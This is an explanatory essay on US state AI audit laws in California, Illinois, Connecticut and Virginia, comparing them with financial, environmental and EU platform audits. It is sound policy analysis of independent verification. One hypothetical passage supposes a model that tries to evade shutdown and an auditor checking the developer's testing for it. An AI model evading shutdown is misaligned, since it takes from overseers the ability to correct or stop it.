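Virginia has only ordered a study of an auditing framework, although WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts it as a third state with one. The act, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), gave a legislative commission until November 1, 2026, to report on whether such a framework is feasible. The commission had to consider whether measurable metrics exist for the level of risk an AI system poses. California and Connecticut have left that problem to their agencies and to the auditors.

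### What a covered AI audit examines

Both California acts define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has set up for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law. An internal control is a routine for preventing or catching mistakes, such as a rule that the recruiter must approve every rejection the agent proposes. The auditor therefore assesses the company's routines and considers the agent's own behaviour only as evidence about them.

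Legislators had considered definitions that dealt with the AI system more directly. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* describes the 2025 version of that bill, and the committee's analysis of the other bill, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), includes two later versions:

| Version | What a covered audit would examine |
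|---|---|
| AB 1405, 2025 | Whatever a state statute required an independent auditor of an AI system to examine |
| SB 813, June 2026 | Whether the system complied with state law, or met an "advanced safety standard" that required demonstrable outcomes |
| SB 813, with the committee's amendments of July 2026 | How effectively the system operated and how the company had designed its controls, or the same advanced standard |
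| Both acts as signed | The controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law |

Suppose the employer's agent rejects 2,000 people in 2029, and an auditor examines the rule that the recruiter must approve each rejection. The auditor first checks the design and finds that the software holds every rejection until the recruiter clicks "approve". Next, the auditor checks 25 rejections chosen at random and finds an approval for each, so the auditor can be 95% confident that approvals are missing in no more than about 11% of cases. If the auditor then plants 50 wrong rejections and the recruiter approves 45 of them, the control is nearly useless, but an auditor who stopped after the second check would have given it a favourable report.

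The definition does not specify how thorough the audit must be. A reasonable reading is that a control that misses 90% of errors cannot be enough for compliance, so a competent auditor would have to find out whether it works. AB 1405 also requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Under this reading, an auditor can test the agent's behaviour to see whether the controls work.

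How much testing a controls audit involves depends on the underlying law, and these audits are likely to be weakest where the law requires only paperwork. California's privacy rules require the employer to complete a risk assessment, so the necessary control could be a calendar reminder and someone to check that the document covers all nine items. The state's employment discrimination law forbids unjustified disparate impact, and an auditor can hardly judge a control against disparate impact without looking at selection rates. But that law does not require employers to test, so an employer could argue that no particular control is necessary.

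The narrow definition has the advantage that the employer's statistician probably does not need to register, because counting how many men and women get through does not involve examining internal controls. A broader definition could have forced every researcher who runs such a test for a client to pay a fee and follow the state's rules for auditors.

SB 813 leaves more room for evaluation because its definition of an IVO refers to expertise in assessing a system's risks and choosing the metrics for doing so. An IVO does not have to carry out compliance audits, so one could specialise in testing recruiting agents on simulated vacancies, for example. Whether a court must treat the results as relevant under the act depends on the standards the agency identifies by 2028.

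### Audits that companies must undergo

The committee's analysis of SB 813 shows that California lawmakers had repeatedly proposed mandatory AI audits and then removed them. Illinois acted first, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California followed in September with SB 1119, which covers companion chatbots (those people talk to as friends or partners).

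| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is audited | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if they and their affiliates have yearly revenue above $500 million | Operators of companion chatbots, mainly those that admit children |
| Criterion | The act's safety and disclosure duties, including the developer's own safety framework | The act's child-safety duties |
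| What the auditor can draw on | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | The operator's documented risk assessment, its summary of test results and its record of safeguards |
| Who reads the result | The developer; the public and two state offices get redacted copies | The operator; the attorney general, who needs cause to request it |
| Start | January 1, 2028, then yearly | The main safety duties start on July 1, 2027 |

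The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor then checks whether the developer has substantially complied, so the developer writes part of the standard it must meet.

Vague promises are easier to comply with than specific ones. Suppose a developer promises that three outside teams will try to get help with a biological weapon from every new model, and that it will withhold the model if any team succeeds. If it uses only two teams, the auditor must report any material deviation, and the developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that promises only "appropriate testing" could run one test and comply. The act limits this problem by requiring frameworks to describe ten subjects, including risk thresholds and safeguards, so an auditor could find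 that "appropriate testing" is too vague to count as a description. But the act does not say how demanding the thresholds have to be.

The same section of the Illinois act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If a developer states that its model cannot help a novice attack a power grid, an auditor checking compliance has good reason to look at the raw test results, and perhaps to repeat the test. This provision is the clearest way the act could lead an auditor to evaluate a model as well as check compliance.

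The act grants the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" but does not mention running the model, so the auditor may not be able to run it. The developer can also require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot copy the data will struggle to recalculate a result.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those offices ask to see the report, the developer may still withhold trade secrets and security details. The legislature exempted any unredacted copies the offices hold from public-records requests, so it apparently expected them to obtain some full reports.

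None of this would help the employer judge its recruiting agent, even if the agent runs on an audited model. Under the act, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. That definition would not cover a model that caused thousands of employers to reject women with career gaps.

SB 1119 defines a child-safety audit in almost the same words as AB 1405 defines a covered AI audit, but the operator's underlying duties concern the chatbot's behaviour. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child or claiming to be human. Before releasing a new version, the operator must assess the risks and summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm. If it used only public benchmarks,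 it must explain why it ran no other evaluations. California's risk assessment for hiring software has no comparable requirement.

An auditor could therefore justify testing the chatbot itself. Suppose testers pose as 14-year-olds in 500 conversations and the chatbot expresses romantic interest in ten. At that 2% rate, a chatbot that has 100,000 conversations with children each day could express romantic interest in about 2,000 of them. The act does not set an acceptable rate, so the auditor has to decide whether the operator's measures were still "reasonable".

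Few people will see the auditor's report. An earlier draft would have sent every report to the attorney general and let qualified researchers study them, according to an analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 1119*. Under the final act, the attorney general can request a report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Still, an auditor has some reason to be careful, because the lead auditor signs under penalty of perjury and a child harmed by a violation can sue the operator.

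It is unclear whether these auditors will have to join California's registry. The matching definitions suggest they will, starting in 2029. But AB 1405 does not affect audits required by statutes that became operative before its "effective dates", and SB 1119's main duties begin in 2027. The agency can settle this by regulation.

### What published frameworks leave unchecked

Until the Illinois act, state laws on the most capable models relied on what developers disclosed about themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.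 Both the incident reports and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

Illinois used the same template and added an audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required a yearly audit, with the results going to the attorney general, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

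Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model tries to evade shutdown, then reports that a new model's result was below the threshold for concern. A reader in California learns what the developer promised and what it says happened. An Illinois auditor can ask for the results and find out whether the developer tested the version it released, how often it repeated the test and whether it moved the threshold afterwards.

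Incident reports are a different kind of evidence because they describe events that have occurred. But a developer has to notice the event and decide that it meets the legal definition, and the Hugging Face breach did not trigger California's reporting duty. The frameworks still give auditors published promises to check. Without those promises, the Illinois audit's only criterion would be the act's general wording.

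### Four levels of assurance

"Audit" covers anything from a week of interviews to permanent monitoring, so readers need to know how much confidence a given audit supports. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The last column gives an approximate idea of what an auditor could conclude at each level:

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor could conclude |
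|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time, with limited non-public information | These systems did or did not show certain problems, assuming the company was candid |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole | The company's main safety claims matched its records and practices at the time |
| AAL-3 | Verifies more of the claims directly and keeps checking as systems change | The claims still hold, and probably held between inspections |
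| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, using methods designed to withstand deception | The company is very unlikely to be hiding anything important |

Most outside testing of AI models today is at about the first level. The fourth level is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty, but auditors do not yet have all the techniques it requires.

The level an Illinois audit reaches depends on how thorough the auditor is. An auditor who made full use of the act could approach AAL-2, because the act provides for unredacted material and a detailed assessment of the company's controls. An auditor who only compared documents with the list of duties, without examining a system, might not reach AAL-1. Both could sign a report finding that the developer had "substantially complied". The act requires a description of the audit's methods, so a careful reader will be able to tell which kind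 of audit was done unless the developer redacts too much of the description.

The levels would also help the employer. A vendor might advertise its recruiting agent as "independently verified" after an IVO spent three days reviewing it. The employer could ask whether the IVO relied on the vendor's records or ran the agent itself, and whether the finding applies to the current version.

### How compliance could mature into evaluation

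Supporters of independent verification expect the audits to improve with practice. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has developed the idea of independent verification for years, including in work on "regulatory markets" with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In these markets, governments would set the outcomes they want and license private organisations to work out how to achieve them, and those organisations would compete for clients. In Fathom's announcement, Hadfield says Connecticut's pilot turns this concept into "a working framework".

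The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told legislators that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". Supporters can reply that audit requirements create demand, without which few people will train for the profession. If ten developers each spent $2 million a year on the Illinois audit, they could pay for more than 60 specialists at $300,000 each. Those specialists could later test systems that no law requires anyone to audit, including recruiting agents.

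Auditing standards could also build up over time. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to file their operating procedures and explain the basis for any claims about their accuracy, and the state will publish that information except for trade secrets. If one auditor tests recruiting agents on 300 invented candidates and another on 20, clients and lawyers will be able to see the difference. The agency can revise the criteria for IVOs as methods improve, which is easier than amending a statute.

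Legal benefits give companies a reason to pay for good evidence only if courts examine its quality. Suppose a thorough audit costs $200,000 and a superficial one $30,000. Under the early version of SB 813, either could have earned the same presumption of reasonable care, so most companies would have chosen the cheap one. Under the final act, a plaintiff's lawyer can tell the jury that the cheap auditor never ran the system. The final act's weaker benefit therefore gives companies more reason to buy a thorough audit, although it may persuade fewer of them to hire an auditor at all.

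Some companies facing audits support them. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, as Duball and White report in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (2026). In 2024 Anthropic thought it was too early to know which tests the law should require. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted qualified third parties to test the most capable models for four kinds of risk and the government to be able to block a model's release.

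Anthropic's proposal, which the committee's analysis quotes at length, goes further than the Illinois act. Evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and would publish their own review of the developer's risk report, including whether they disagreed with its conclusions. Anthropic also suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. The company's support weakens the claim that nobody could carry out meaningful audits, though it does not prove that audits work.

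Andrew Selbst, a law professor, makes a more modest case in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He expects companies to adapt assessment duties to their own interests, but he thinks the duties can still make developers consider harms early and leave records that help regulators learn how the technology is built. On that view, even a poor first round of audits could help a state write a better law, as long as the state can read the reports.

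### How compliance can remain paperwork

Congress banned discrimination at work without specifying how employers should comply. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how personnel departments responded by creating policies, complaint procedures and training programmes, many of which did little to change who got hired or promoted. Employers and their advisers came to regard these structures as compliance, and judges eventually did too. In an earlier study, Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures without asking whether they worked.

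The covered AI audit could repeat that history, because it examines internal controls, the kind of structure Edelman describes, and SB 813 makes some audits relevant in court. A jury could hear that an independent auditor found the employer's approval process sound without hearing that the recruiter approves nearly everything. The act still lets the plaintiff point this out, which the early presumption would have made much harder.

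*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf et al., 2021) describes a related problem. The "impacts" in an assessment are measurements that somebody chose to represent harm, and they can diverge from what people experience. An IVO could certify the recruiting agent because its impact ratios are above 0.8, even though candidates mainly complain that it keeps offering them interviews during school pick-up. The organisations that choose the measurements therefore have considerable power.

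Companies will have a say in that choice. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but does not require them to include workers or job applicants. The agency must consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate". The engineers should be included because they know how the systems fail, but they may prefer tests that their products already pass. The requirement for demonstrable outcomes was removed from the bill before the working groups existed.

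Auditors will also depend financially on their clients. If five firms share the ten Illinois developers equally, each has two clients, and losing one would halve its income from these audits. California and Illinois both forbid payments that depend on the result, but a dissatisfied client can still choose another auditor the next year, so auditors may have a financial reason to avoid harsh reports.

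Business groups have raised concerns about standards. In the committee's analysis, the trade association TechNet warns that California, Connecticut and Ohio are developing different frameworks, so companies could face conflicting definitions of best practice. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that a proposed seven-person commission could write standards for health care, finance and every other field. At a hearing on AB 1405, its representative called the auditor registry "premature" because the profession had no objective standards, according to Citizen Portal.

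These are fair concerns for a vendor that sells one product in fifty states, and the legislature acted on them. SB 813 as signed has no commission, and the agency must align its criteria with existing professional standards and accept similar audits done for other purposes where practicable. But the established standards for managing AI mostly describe how a company should organise its work. Relying on them makes compliance cheaper and more uniform, but it also makes it more likely that an auditor will review how the company is organised without running the agent.

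### How mandatory audits have worked elsewhere

Supporters of independent verification favour the comparison with financial auditing, which shows that a legal duty can build a skilled profession. US law has required public companies to have their accounts audited since the 1930s. But auditors still depended on their clients for income, which was a serious weakness. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts.

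Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services auditors can sell to audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Even so, the failure rate is high for a profession with detailed standards and decades of experience, and the public knows about it only because the board inspects audits.

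California plans no such inspections. Under AB 1405 the agency may investigate an auditor after a report of misconduct, but only the client is sure to see the audit, and a client has little reason to complain that an auditor was too lenient. AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employees if they report violations, and they may be a more useful source of reports than clients.

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires auditors of larger public companies to give an opinion on internal controls alongside their opinion on the accounts. For the opinion on the accounts, they confirm bank balances and count stock, which can reveal missing money even when the controls look sound. A covered AI audit includes an opinion on controls but not necessarily an equivalent of the opinion on the accounts.

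Evidence from environmental review supports both sides. The political scientist Serge Taylor found in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) that the duty to write impact statements led federal agencies to hire environmental specialists, who gained influence partly because outsiders could criticise the statements and sue. That fits the argument that demand creates expertise. But the Supreme Court confirmed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the law does not require agencies to choose the less harmful option. Paul Culhane and colleagues compared the forecasts in 29 statements with what later happened and found that many of the forecasts were too vague to test properly.

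The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

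The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure than an AI agent's behaviour. But the experiment suggests that bans on contingent payment, which California and Illinois rely on, address only part of the problem. It also supports Anthropic's suggestion of pooled funding, which neither state adopted.

The closest comparison is the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for a yearly independent audit, and the public can read the report. The detailed rules let auditors run experiments on a platform's algorithms. In the first reports, published in late 2024, some auditors relied on the platforms' own definitions and benchmarks wherever the law was vague, much as Edelman would have predicted. But auditors also reported negative findings that anyone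 could read, and California's acts don't guarantee that kind of public access.

The European Commission conducts its own investigations in addition to using the audits. It opened an investigation into the social network X in December 2023, before the first audit reports, and fined it €120 million two years later for failings that included an inadequate advertising archive. Illinois also lets its attorney general sue developers, but the act does not provide for a staff of technical investigators comparable to the Commission's. The attorney general will depend heavily on redacted reports by auditors the developers chose.

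Connecticut has the best opportunity to find out whether verification works, because its pilot already includes an outside evaluation. The university's researchers could choose a few verified products at random, test them again without warning and compare the results with what the IVOs reported. They would learn much more this way than by counting the companies that took part and asking whether they were satisfied.
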